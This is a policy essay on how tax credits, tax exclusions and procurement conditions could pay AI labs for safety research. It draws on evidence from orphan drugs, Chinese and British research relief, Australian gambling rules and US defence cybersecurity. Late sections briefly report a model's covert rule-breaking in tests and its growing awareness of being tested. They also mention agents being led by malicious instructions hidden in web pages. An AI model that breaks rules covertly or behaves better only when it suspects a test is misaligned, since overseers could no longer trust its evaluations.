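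Companies seem to have reacted more visibly to a threat to their revenue. The 2022 law that allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices originally exempted orphan drugs only if they treated a single rare disease. Since then, the number of drugs receiving a second orphan designation has fallen by 48 percent, while first designations have held steady, according to BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress*. The figures come from a research group funded by the drug industry, but the pattern closely matches the incentive the exemption created.

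### The cost of an added drug

Treasury estimated that companies claimed $2.3 billion of orphan drug credits in 2017, when the FDA was approving almost 50 orphan drugs a year. That is about $46 million in credits per approved drug, including credits for drugs that failed. Knowledge Ecology International's *Orphan Drug Timeline* points to a similar figure, with qualifying trial costs of $86 million to $102 million per approved use.

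The cost per added drug depends on how many orphan drugs would have been developed without the credit. Ernst & Young estimated, in an industry-backed study reported by RAPS, that a third would not have been, which implies a cost of about $140 million per added drug. The share may be much lower now that orphan drugs are so profitable. Their median price in 2015 was nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times that of other drugs. Vertex earned $700 million in 2016 from Kalydeco, which treats a mutation found in only 4 to 5 percent of people with cystic fibrosis. Bagley and colleagues argue that when a drug would be profitable anyway, the credit just transfers money from taxpayers to its manufacturer. If only one orphan drug in ten depended on the credit, each added drug would cost $460 million.

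The credit could still be good value. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, quoted by the Pacific Research Institute (2017), estimated that each additional orphan drug eventually prevents 499 deaths. Even at $460 million per additional drug, the credit would cost less than $1 million per death prevented, though patients and insurers would also pay for the drug. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an alignment method.

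### Rare diseases and AI safety

The FDA can check a patient count, such as the number of Americans with cystic fibrosis, without relying on the company's account of its motives, whereas only an AI lab knows why it ran a particular experiment. The closest equivalent to a rare disease in AI would be research that earns a lab too little to be worth doing. Congress tried a similar definition for orphan drugs in 1983 and had to add a simpler one, based on the number of patients, a year later. A profitability test would work even less well for AI labs, because they put many techniques into one model and cannot say how much revenue each one earned.

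A drug also has to pass the FDA's review before its maker can sell it. A company can claim the credit for trials that fail, but it makes money only if the drug works, so it has good reason to run serious trials. An AI lab, by contrast, could collect a safety credit for years on methods that nobody used.

Insurers pay for orphan drugs, but a safety method may have no buyer. Suppose a method would cost a lab $100 million to develop but be worth only $10 million to it, because most of the benefit would go to strangers. The lab would need a 90 percent subsidy to break even, far more than a 25 percent credit. At that cost, the credit would change the lab's decision only for projects worth between $75 million and $100 million to it, such as better protection for business customers' data, and those projects need public money least.

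Labs could also copy the subgroup tactic by claiming the credit for research on a narrow safety problem and then using the result to make their whole product more attractive, much as a drug company sells to patients outside the approved group. Yin could look for such sales in prescription records. No similar records exist for AI models, so a rule requiring labs to repay the credit would be very hard to enforce.

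The comparison works better for security tools. A company that builds software to stop thieves from copying a model can test it against a specification and sell it to several labs. A credit might also produce a burst of alignment work if labs have methods that worked in small experiments but never paid to try them on a full-sized model. Yin's results for the rarest diseases suggest that such a burst would fade once the labs had tried those methods.

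### Allocation and finance

Yin found that trials for rare diseases rose relative to trials for more common ones, which is consistent with Arbel's view that the orphan credit solved "an allocation problem" rather than a shortage of money.

Part of the response probably came from companies that needed money. The credit was worth only 0.3 percent of the industry's research spending from 1990 to 1994, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Yang cites, and small and biotechnology companies may have received a disproportionate share. Orphan status also helps young companies raise money. *Orphan Drug Designations as Valuable Intangible Assets for IPO Investors* (Gorry and Useche, 2018) found that it attracted investors in initial public offerings more strongly than patent applications did. A lab with as much cash as Anthropic does not have the same need for money.

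Arbel is right that a credit can redirect a rich company's research, but the drug evidence supports this mainly for projects that were already close to profitable. A drug company that turned to a rare disease got a new product that usually faced little competition and often sold at a very high price, whereas a lab that moves researchers from its next model to alignment may get nothing to sell. Yin's estimates also come from a period when the credit was 50 percent, twice the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for safety research.

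Arbel's essay also describes a possible substitute for exclusivity, in which labs could patent safety methods but would have to license them to competitors at modest royalties. In the earlier example of a $100 million method worth $10 million to its developer, three rivals paying $25 million each would bring the total return to $85 million, enough to justify the project with a 25 percent credit but not without one. Rivals would probably pay that much only if their customers or the law required them to use the method.

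## Relabelled research in China and false claims in Britain

A company can get a research subsidy by doing more research or by relabelling work it already does. Yin could see only indirect signs of relabelling, in drug companies' choice of patient groups. Better measurements come from China and Britain. Chinese tax returns are detailed enough to show costs moving between categories, and the British tax authority inspected a random sample of claims.

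### The Chinese thresholds

China's InnoCom programme cut the tax rate on "high-tech" companies to 15 percent. The normal rate was 33 percent for Chinese companies before 2008 and 25 percent afterwards. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. From 2008 that share was 6 percent for companies with sales under 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4 percent for those with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3 percent for larger ones. Companies also had to undergo a special audit and meet looser rules about graduate staff and high-tech products.

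The lower rate applied to all of a company's profit, so a little more research could save a lot of tax. Suppose a company had sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and research spending of 29 million. It would owe 25 million yuan in tax. Reporting another 1 million yuan of research would bring it to the 3 percent threshold and cut its tax to about 15 million.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Companies clustered just above the 3, 4 and 6 percent thresholds, each size group only at its own. Large foreign-owned companies had other tax breaks before 2008 and did not cluster then. After the government abolished those breaks, they clustered at 3 percent too.

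The researchers then estimated how many companies would have reported each level of research without the programme, using the companies too far from a threshold to respond to it. By this estimate, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25 percent among large companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

### Real research and relabelled costs

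Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, together with office salaries, business travel and equipment. Companies could relabel one of these other costs as research, and an auditor might not notice. They could not easily invent spending, because the tax authority held invoices from their suppliers.

Relabelling shows up in a company's accounts. If the company reclassifies 1 million yuan of office costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall by 1 million, whereas hiring new scientists need not change those expenses.

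Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each threshold. The drop was 1.4 percent of sales at small companies, 1.3 percent at medium-sized ones and 0.8 percent at large ones, where it equalled about a quarter of the research spending needed to qualify. Companies showed no such drop at the thresholds for other size groups. The researchers also checked whether companies understated their sales, overstated their size or shifted other kinds of cost, and found no sign of it.

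Companies that reach a threshold may differ from those that fall short, so the drop alone does not measure relabelling. The researchers therefore built a model in which each company chooses how much real research to do and how much to relabel, and fitted it to the data on large companies. On average, relabelled costs made up 24.2 percent of the research that participating companies reported. The share was 4.3 percent at the tenth percentile of companies and 42.3 percent at the ninetieth. Companies with few promising projects relabelled most. Real research also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median company.

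Some of the drop may have innocent causes. A company might have started counting research that it used to record as office costs, or cut its office budget to pay for scientists. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop had such causes, their main results barely changed, but they could not establish the true proportion.

Their method would not work on an AI lab. If a lab reported $300 million more safety spending and $300 million less capability spending, it might have relabelled some teams, or it might equally have moved them to safety work, which is what the government was paying for. The accounts would look the same either way, so someone would have to look at the work.

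### Thresholds compared with credits

Chen and colleagues used the model to estimate how other tax breaks would perform. With a 6 percent threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21 percent to 10 percent would raise the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points.

They also compared the programme with a US-style credit of 20 percent on research spending above a base. On their measure of the tax cost of inducing real research, the Chinese programme scored 2.5 and the credit, without relabelling, about 0.15. But a credit open to every company spreads auditors more thinly, which makes relabelling less risky for companies. If companies relabelled as much under the credit as under the Chinese programme, the credit's cost rose to 4.13. The two schemes cost the same when relabelling made up about 14 percent of reported research.

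There are so few frontier labs that a government could inspect them all, so it would not need a threshold to decide where to focus its auditors. A threshold would also strongly tempt labs to relabel other work as safety research. Suppose a lab got a large tax break for devoting 10 percent of its research computing to safety. A lab at 6 percent, the figure Anthropic estimated for itself in July, would need another 4 percentage points. If its research computing cost $24 billion a year, it would have to redirect or relabel $960 million of work a year to qualify.

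### Error and fraud in British research relief

The table shows the share of research tax relief that HMRC, Britain's tax authority, estimates went to companies not entitled to it. The figures for the last two years are projections.

| Year | Scheme for smaller companies | Scheme for large companies, open to all from April 2024 | All research relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 25% (£1.2 billion) | about £0.1 billion | 17.6% (£1.34 billion) |
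| 2022–23 | 14.7% (£652 million) | 3.3% (£107 million) | 9.9% (£759 million) |
| 2023–24 | 11.1% (£347 million) | 3.2% (£146 million) | 6.4% (£493 million) |
| 2024–25 | 11.0% (£253 million) | 3.1% (£189 million) | 5.3% (£442 million) |
| 2025–26 | 11.0% (£131 million) | 4.4% (£344 million) | 5.3% (£475 million) |

The 2021–22 figures come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) and TaxWatch's *The SME R&D tax relief scheme*. The loss that year was nearly four times HMRC's original estimate, according to TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?*. HMRC now opens enquiries into randomly chosen claims, which also catches errors in claims that had not seemed suspicious.

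haskelecon (2026), an economics blog, quotes HMRC's report on claims from 2020–21, when error and fraud accounted for 16.7 percent of the money. About half of all claims broke the rules in some way, but inspectors saw signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent. The other companies that broke the rules had claimed for work that did not qualify, presumably through carelessness or optimism. A lab that relabelled capability research would probably look more like these companies than like a fraudster.

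### The claims agents

Many small companies would never have thought of claiming without an agent. TaxWatch describes a small industry of claim "factories" that offered to prepare claims for a commission. Some were legitimate, but others sent HMRC thousands of implausible claims. Football clubs claimed for players' wages by saying the players were taking part in "nutritional research", and other businesses claimed for installing a fridge. notltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* cites a 2022 investigation by The Times that found a claim for developing a pub's vegan menu.

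HMRC generally paid first and checked later, if at all. An agent on commission earned more from a bigger claim, but the company normally had to repay the money if an inspector rejected the claim. Frontier labs have their own tax departments and do not need an agent to tell them that a credit exists. They could still hire advisers on commission to search their research for anything that might count as safety, and Congress could prevent that by banning commissions on safety claims.

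### What the British reforms changed

In August 2023 HMRC began requiring a form with every claim, on which companies describe their projects and name any agent they used. It also increased the number of its research relief inspectors from 100 in 2021–22 to more than 500 in 2024–25, according to Cooper Parry's *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25*. In April 2024 the government merged the two schemes into a single 20 percent credit, keeping a more generous credit only for loss-making small companies that do a lot of research.

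HMRC believes the form has reduced bad claims. Its estimate for 2023–24 rests on a random sample of claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024, after the form became compulsory. Inspectors had finished 334 enquiries when HMRC made the estimate, and 109 of those claims included spending that did not qualify. HMRC left out a later round of random enquiries, of which it had closed only 61 percent. The estimated error rate in the small-company scheme fell from 14.7 to 11.1 percent, but the true rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 7.4 to 15.5 percent, so the fall may be due to chance. The much larger fall a year earlier came before the form existed, and increased inspections and bad publicity for the agents seem more likely to explain it.

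The merger may have done little more than move errors from one scheme to another. HMRC's projections assume that smaller companies still get 11 percent of their relief wrongly, whichever scheme they use. Of the £344 million that HMRC expects to lose through the merged scheme in 2025–26, £278 million is from claims by smaller companies. The auditors expect HMRC to report the real effect, based on random enquiries, in its accounts for 2028–29.

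Inspections still look worth the money. If 500 inspectors each cost £100,000 a year, the total would be £50 million a year. Annual losses fell by about £850 million between 2021–22 and 2023–24, so the inspectors would have paid for themselves if they had caused even a tenth of that fall. But the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* criticises the level of error and fraud in research relief, as its auditors have every year since 2019–20. They are now considering whether to tolerate more than 1 percent, because pushing errors below that might cost more than it saved.

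Large companies do much better, with an error rate of about 1.3 percent. This gives some support to the idea that companies with reputations to protect do not cheat for small sums. But HMRC based the estimate on desk reviews of 106 claims, which are less thorough than full enquiries. A large engineering company also has plenty of work that is plainly research, so it seldom needs to argue about doubtful cases. With a safety credit, the doubtful cases at a frontier lab would be part of its main research spending.

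### Projects that are both safety and capability research

Training on human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method made the model better at following instructions and easier to sell, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

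Robustness work has the same double use. A lab might train an AI agent to ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page. This protects users from data theft, but a bank would also insist on it before buying the agent.

Interpretability research can help someone build a better model, although it looks like a safer category because a researcher who studies how a model reaches its answers is not directly trying to improve it. When Stanford researchers designed H3, a faster type of language model, in 2022, they tested their ideas on a task taken from Anthropic's interpretability research.

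In a cyber evaluation, a lab builds a simulated company network and lets a model try to break in, to learn whether the model is too dangerous to release. The lab can also use the same network to make the model better at hacking, by rewarding it for each successful break-in and training it on the results. The engineers who built the network may have done identical work in both cases.

A subsidy could therefore depend on how a lab uses the work as well as on the topic of the work. For example, a lab might be allowed to claim for a simulated network only if it never trained models on it. Inspectors could check that against the lab's computing records more easily than they could determine what the engineers had intended.

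### Safety scores that track general ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gave an early reason to doubt that a government could avoid these questions by paying labs for safer models, as measured by safety tests. The researchers combined each of dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability. Then they checked how closely results on each safety test followed that score.

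The correlation between general capability and test score was roughly 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. General capability therefore accounts for about two thirds of the differences between models' scores. A lab could improve its score on either test by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. But more capable models tended to do worse on a test of whether they withheld, or lacked, knowledge useful for making weapons.

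These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and many of the tests are now too easy for the strongest models. A test that correlates highly with capability can still measure something important, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But the high correlation means that labs will make this kind of progress without a subsidy. The case for a subsidy is stronger for problems that greater capability does not help with or makes worse.

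Later tests have tried to separate honesty from knowledge. In 2025 several of the same researchers published MASK, which first asks a model what it believes and then pressures it to say something else. A model that is wrong about the facts does not count as lying. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Tests like this would be a better basis for a subsidy than TruthfulQA, although a lab could still train its models to pass them.

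Arbel acknowledges that many safety tests track general capability. He argues that labs would be irrational to divert a modest safety subsidy, which may be true of a lab that takes money for an alignment project and secretly spends it on something else. But the argument does not apply to a lab that simply reports its robustness team's existing work as safety research on its tax return, because that lab diverts nothing.

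The lab's risk is also small. A lab that claims a 25 percent credit on $200 million of doubtful work stands to gain $50 million. If the IRS rejects the claim, the lab repays the $50 million and may owe the usual 20 percent penalty, another $10 million. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, the lab gains on average unless the chance of rejection is above 83 percent. A lab with a respectable argument could often avoid the penalty altogether, and it could make such an argument for each of the projects above. A technical dispute about whether robustness counts as safety would not hurt its reputation much either.

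### Ways to limit relabelling

Congress could pay only for a short list of activities, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and detecting deception. That would exclude human feedback and most work on making products reliable. The list would have to be specific. China limited its tax break to certain industries, but defined them so broadly that, according to Chen and colleagues, the rule was easy to meet. A specific list goes out of date, though, and a lab with a good idea that wasn't on it would get nothing for that idea, so Congress could let a technical agency revise the list every year.

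Outside certification alone does not prevent relabelling. In 2008 China moved certification from local science officials to national ministries and the tax bureau, and companies still had to undergo a special audit. The relabelled quarter of reported research comes from the years after that change. An auditor who checks invoices can confirm that a company paid a researcher, but not what the researcher did. A certifier for AI research would need inside access like that of embedded evaluators. The British agents also show why the certifier should earn a fixed fee rather than a share of the credit.

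The evidence is strongest for random audits, at least for measuring the problem. Because there are so few labs, a government would sample projects within each lab instead of choosing among labs. If a lab claimed for 500 projects and a tenth of them were not safety work, inspecting 50 at random would almost certainly catch at least one. The government could then cut the whole claim in proportion to the share of inspected projects that were not safety work.

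Suppose a lab has $1 billion of genuine safety work and adds $200 million of relabelled work. If inspectors recognise every relabelled project they sample, the reduction cancels the extra claim on average. If they recognise only half of them, the lab still gets credit for about $100 million of relabelled work, worth $25 million at a 25 percent rate. Better inspectors or a narrower definition would help more than a larger sample, which would not correct the inspectors' judgement.

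If a government pays for results, it need not check which team produced them or how the lab labelled the work. The results must be ones a lab cannot get just by training a larger model. A government could pay only for the part of a safety score above what the model's general capability would predict, and keep the test questions secret. Models may still behave better when they suspect a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research reported that special training had cut secret rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent of test cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

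Arbel also proposes rewarding labs with prestige, through a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, because a lab cannot reliably fake prestige. He cites the US government's Baldrige award for quality, which was created in 1987 and carries no cash prize. A safety programme for American workplaces offers participants little more than a flag and a listing, and their injury rates are about half their industries' averages. But safe workplaces are more likely to apply, so the programme may not have caused much of the difference. A leaderboard built on tests like TruthfulQA would mostly reward the lab with the most capable model.

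Results are easier to judge in security. A government could hire professional hackers to try to steal a lab's model and pay the lab if they had not succeeded after three months. Relabelling research would not help the lab, and a more capable model would not automatically be harder to steal. The government would have to choose the hackers itself and make sure they had enough skill and money to resemble a determined foreign intelligence service.

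## Conditions on tax breaks for Australian gambling research and US clean energy

A government that wants more safety work can change a tax break that companies already use instead of creating a new one. In 2026, Australia excluded research on gambling and tobacco from its research incentive, except for work on reducing harm. In 2022, the US Congress kept every clean energy project eligible for tax credits but made the credits five times as large for projects that met its labour rules.

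### The gambling exclusion

Australia's Research and Development Tax Incentive replaces a company's ordinary deduction for research with a larger reduction in its tax bill. For companies with turnover of A$20 million or more, the reduction equals the company tax rate plus a premium. According to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 56, 2025-26* (2026), the premium is 8.5 percent on research up to 2 percent of the company's total spending and 16.5 percent on research above that. Only the premium is a subsidy, because an ordinary deduction would have saved the company the rest.

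In October 2024 the tax office began publishing the names of companies that used the scheme. The Australian Financial Review found that the betting company Tabcorp had claimed for A$43 million of research spending and the poker machine maker Aristocrat for A$18.9 million. With three other gambling companies, the total was A$87.7 million. The *R&DTI tax transparency reports* list this spending, not the tax saved. At the premium rates, the subsidy on the total was between A$7.5 million and A$14.5 million.

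The government announced the exclusion that December. It became law on June 30, 2026, but covers income years starting on or after July 1, 2025, so it applies to research that companies had already done. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee (2026) puts the budget gain at A$10 million a year for gambling and tobacco together. That is tiny next to the A$16.2 billion of research that 12,956 companies claimed in 2022–23, according to the ATO's *R&D population overview* (2025).

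Australian law excludes from the R&D Tax Incentive any activity that "relates to" gambling, a gambling service or a "gambling-like practice". An activity is exempt from this exclusion if the company conducts it solely to generate new knowledge about minimising harm from gambling. Swanson Reed's *Exposure draft released for exclusion of gambling and tobacco companies* (2025) quotes this wording from the government's draft, which Parliament passed with minimal amendment, according to BDO's *R&D Tax Incentive exclusions*. Tobacco research can qualify if its sole purpose is to learn about medicines that reduce the harm or ways to give up nicotine.

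The official explanatory material for the draft gives the example of a company that builds software to forecast sporting events and produce better-targeted odds. The work is experimental and would normally qualify, but it is excluded because it relates to gambling. By contrast, Fullstack's *Gaming & Tobacco R&D Tax Incentive Updates* suggests that a tool to keep people off gambling sites they have banned themselves from would still qualify. Swanson Reed's *Law now passed to exclude tobacco and gambling activities from eligibility* (2026) summarises the government's guidance after the law passed, which confirms that the incentive remains open to every industry. A bookmaker can therefore still claim for research on addiction.

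Nobody knows yet how companies have responded. They have ten months after the end of an income year to register their research, so many will not file their first claims under the new rule until early 2027.

### Disputes over the wording

Most of the published criticism comes from tax advisers, who earn fees from research claims, but some of their points are good. RSM asks whether the law looks at the purpose of the research or at what somebody might later do with the results. A random number generator is useful in both gambling and cybersecurity. A model of gamblers' behaviour could help a company protect addicts or advertise to them.

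The video game industry had a similar complaint. A separate Australian tax break for games excludes only those "substantially comprised of" gambling or gambling-like practices, but the research rule has no such limit. The industry's trade body asked the government to add one, according to the Parliamentary Library, but the bill kept the broader wording. A studio that puts randomised rewards in an otherwise ordinary game may not know whether its research is excluded.

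The word "solely" is also unusually strict. Most activities on Australia's list of exclusions can still qualify if their dominant purpose is to support eligible research, but gambling research cannot. BDO objects that companies usually have more than one reason for doing research. The strictness makes relabelling harder but not impossible. Fullstack advised startups to "reframe for harm minimisation" and asked whether they could "spin" their innovations toward preventing addiction.

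### A similar exclusion for AI

Australia's law is the closest legal model for withholding support from most research in a field while still paying for the safety part. Section 41 of the US tax code already lists excluded activities, and Congress could add research on frontier AI models, with an exception for work done solely to reduce the risk of serious harm. RSM says Australia's incentive had been neutral between industries since 1985 and that no other country is considering a similar exclusion, so the law is a single, very new precedent.

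Removing the credit from capability research would raise revenue. A lab that now earns a net 7 cents on an extra dollar of wages for any research would earn it only on safety work. This would change the price of safety research relative to capability research about as much as a new 7 percent credit for safety would. The change would be smaller for a training project that spends most of its money on chips, because most computing already earns no credit.

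Congress would also have to recalculate the base. A lab that spent $1 billion on safety research this year and averaged $8 billion a year on all research over the previous three would get no credit, because $1 billion is less than half of $8 billion. Section 41 already requires companies to count past and present spending consistently, so applying the exclusion to both should solve the problem.

The Australian wording would cause problems if applied to AI. The broad phrase "relates to" might cover a chip designer or a cloud company that sells to labs. Under a sole-purpose test, an evaluation that only measures whether a model can help make a weapon would qualify, but work that also makes a model easier to sell, such as robustness training and training on human feedback, probably would not. The test would exclude a lot of relabelled work, but also some of the most useful safety research. A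 dominant-purpose test would allow more work to qualify, but labs would argue about which purpose was dominant.

### The clean-energy multiplier

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave companies a tax credit worth 6 percent of the cost of a solar farm, wind farm or other clean power project, or 30 percent if the project met rules on wages and apprentices. Credits paid per unit of electricity were also five times higher for projects that met the rules. The traditional rate for solar was 30 percent, so developers had reason to see the 6 percent rate as a penalty, although Congress presented the higher rate as a bonus.

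A project earns the full rate only if everyone who builds it receives at least the prevailing wage, which the Labor Department sets for each trade and area. For projects started in 2024 or later, apprentices must also do at least 15 percent of the hours. Projects under one megawatt are exempt, as are those that began construction before January 29, 2023.

The developer is responsible for its contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff. It needs payroll records that show each worker's trade, hours and pay, and it must check them against the right wage table. An electrician who also digs trenches may fall under two rates. If workers were underpaid, the developer can keep the full credit by paying them the difference with interest and paying the IRS a penalty of $5,000 per underpaid worker. Penalties are higher for deliberate violations. A developer that asks a registered training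 programme for apprentices and is refused, or gets no reply within five business days, counts as having made a good-faith effort.

There is little public evidence on how many projects comply, but developers have a strong financial reason to. If labour accounts for $15 million of the solar farm's cost and the wage rules raise that by a fifth, the developer spends $3 million to gain $24 million. The 2022 law also lets developers sell the credits for cash. Buyers can lose money if the IRS later rejects the claim, so they usually ask for the payroll records and often for insurance. Much of the checking therefore happens before the IRS sees anything. This shows that developers care about documentation, but not that the rules raised pay, since some workers would have earned the prevailing wage anyway.

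Congress cut back the credits in July 2025. The 2022 law had promised them into the 2030s, but wind and solar projects must now have begun construction by July 4, 2026, or be in service by the end of 2027. The multiplier survived for projects that still qualify. A contractor that had hired apprentices expecting ten years of solar work lost much of its reason to train them, even though the apprenticeship rule remained.

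### A condition on a $2 billion research credit

Congress could apply the same multiplier to the research credit. A lab would get the full credit if it met a published standard for security or evaluation, and one fifth of it otherwise. A lab eligible for a $2 billion annual credit would get $400 million if it missed the standard, a loss of $1.6 billion a year.

For comparison, take a 25 percent bonus credit paid only on safety spending. The lab already spends $1 billion a year on safety. Meeting the standard would cost another $400 million a year, mostly for stronger protection against theft of its models. The lab itself would gain $100 million from that protection, so the upgrade has a net cost of $300 million before any tax incentive.

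| | Full or one-fifth credit | 25 percent bonus on safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Credit without the upgrade | $400 million | $2.25 billion |
| Credit with the upgrade | $2 billion | $2.35 billion |
| Reward for upgrading | $1.6 billion | $100 million |
| Lab's gain or loss from upgrading | gain of $1.3 billion | loss of $200 million |
| Added cost to the government | none | $250 million to $350 million |

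The condition rewards the same upgrade 16 times as much and costs the government nothing extra. The bonus would have to reach 75 percent before the lab broke even, and at that rate the government would pay $1.05 billion a year, most of it for work the lab was already doing. (Deductions and the rules on overlapping tax breaks shrink all of these amounts by about 21 percent, so they do not change the comparison.)

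The table leaves out two weaknesses of the condition. A lab that has met the standard gains nothing by going further, whereas a bonus rewards every extra dollar spent. The condition also works only if meeting the standard costs less than the money at stake, and $1.6 billion is about nine days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The money at stake depends on a company's research budget, not on how dangerous its models are. Meta would risk about $3.1 billion of its 2025 credit, partly because of research unrelated to frontier AI. A smaller developer with a $20 million credit would risk only $16 million, so it would not spend $400 million on security to keep that money, even if its model were as attractive to thieves as Meta's.

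Labs would also see the condition as a tax increase, because they can already claim the full credit. Clean-energy developers accepted the wage rules as part of a law that extended and enlarged their subsidies. Congress could offer labs a similar exchange by letting those that met the standard count rented computing toward the credit, a change OpenAI has asked for. The lab in the earlier example, which rents $10 billion of computing, would gain $1.12 billion by meeting the standard and keep its existing credit if it didn't. Most of the money would still subsidise capability research.

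### Labs with no tax bill

A company that owes no tax loses nothing immediately when a government cuts its credit. The problem is milder for Australian betting companies, which pay some tax. Five of them won A$5.4 billion from gamblers in 2023–24 but reported taxable income of only A$382 million and paid A$107 million in company tax, according to The Australia Institute's *Wagering companies and company tax* (2026). The Australian incentive would have little influence on a frontier lab anyway, because the premium applies only to the first A$150 million of research a year, which limits a lab's gain to a little under A$25 million.

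A US lab can carry its research credit forward, so a condition on the credit still matters to a loss-making lab that expects to make a profit within a few years. Congress could strengthen the incentive by letting labs that met the standard sell their credits, as the clean-energy rule allows. A loss-making lab would then receive cash straight away. The government would lose the revenue sooner, and some of the money would go to the companies that bought the credits at a discount.

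### Changes of government

Both precedents give companies reason to doubt that a rule will last. Within months of Australia's announcement, the betting industry was lobbying to get its tax break back, Brookes reported in *Gambling firms lobby for return to R&D tax breaks*. In May 2026 the government announced a rewrite of the whole incentive, which will start in July 2028, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Research and Development Tax Incentive*.

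Australian companies can ask the industry department for an advance finding, a legally binding decision that their research is eligible. Under the 2026 law, these findings no longer bind the tax office where the new exclusion applies. BDO warns that this could discourage long-term investment.

A condition is probably safer in the US research credit, which is long established and has supporters in almost every industry, than in a new credit that only AI labs use. But a later Congress could drop the condition and keep the credit, which labs would welcome. Security equipment and staff would remain at first, although a lab might stop maintaining them. Expensive evaluations before every release could end much sooner.

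### Checks by the tax authority

The IRS cannot judge whether an AI lab could protect its models from a foreign intelligence service. For clean energy tax breaks, it relies on the Labor Department's figures for what workers such as electricians should earn. Australia also divides the work between agencies. According to *Check if you are eligible for the R&D Tax Incentive*, the industry department decides whether an activity is eligible and the tax office decides whether the company is. For AI, the IRS would only need to check that the lab has a valid certificate from an approved assessor.

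A condition on the whole credit is easier to administer than a safety credit in one respect, because the assessor answers one question about each lab instead of classifying hundreds of projects. Reclassifying a capability team as a safety team would not help the lab pass. But judging whether a lab meets a security standard takes more judgement than checking wages against a table. If $1.6 billion depended on a single pass or fail, the lab would hire the best lawyers it could find to dispute a failure, and an assessor might hesitate to report one.

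The clean-energy rules for correcting mistakes could relieve some of that pressure. A lab that failed one control, for example by giving too many employees access to a model's files, could keep the credit if it fixed the problem within 90 days and paid a penalty. A good-faith exception would be riskier, because a lab could request a test of a new model in the busiest week of the year, then claim that it had tried when no approved evaluator was free within five days.

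## Cybersecurity rules for US defence suppliers

Tax breaks give a government little influence over a company that owes no tax, but the government can also refuse to buy from it. The US Department of Defense has the longest record of using that threat to make private companies spend more on security. Since 2017 it has required suppliers that handle sensitive information to maintain 110 security controls, and for most of that time it has relied on them to report their own compliance. A plan to have outside assessors check compliance began to take effect in November 2025, but the department suspended the main part of it eight months later.

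### The 110 controls

The rules protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as the technical drawings for an aircraft part. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and many keep such files on their own computers. The security controls they must follow come from a list written by NIST, the US standards agency, and include requiring a second proof of identity at log-in, fixing known software flaws and recording who has used a system.

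At first a company promised to follow the list simply by signing the contract. From late 2020 it also had to score itself and report the result. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each missing control, depending on the control's importance, and the lowest possible score is −203.

The Pentagon's inspector general visited a small group of contractors for a 2019 audit and found that they did not consistently apply the controls. Some had weak passwords, lacked the second log-in step or had left known flaws unfixed. The officials who awarded the contracts had no process for checking compliance. In 2023 the inspector general reviewed five years of its audits and found many of the same weaknesses.

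The security company CyberSheath commissioned a survey of 300 contractors in 2022, and 87 percent reported scores below 70. All of them had been under the same contractual duty for nearly five years. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits from poor results, but the contractors were reporting their own scores.

### The certification scheme

After the 2019 audit, Congress told the Pentagon to create a consistent framework for contractors' security. In response, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, then simplified it to three levels after small companies complained about the cost.

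| Level | Information | Security requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that is not public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years, or self-assessment for less sensitive work |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Assessment by the Pentagon every three years |

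Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A separate body, the Cyber AB, accredits the private firms that do the outside assessments. A contractor chooses and pays its own assessor, which gives the assessor some reason to be lenient.

The Pentagon planned to introduce the scheme over three years. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and made self-assessment a condition of winning a contract. Phase 2 would have required outside assessments a year later, with Level 3 assessments following in 2027. Contractors therefore never faced a general requirement for an outside assessment, although some Pentagon offices had begun to ask for one early, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

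CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the Pentagon expected a small company's first outside assessment to cost about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. The estimate excludes the security controls themselves, which companies were already supposed to have. The Small Business Administration, which speaks for small firms within the government, put the cost at up to $593,800 per company, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The two agencies probably counted different things, and the cost of bringing a neglected network up to standard could explain much of the gap.

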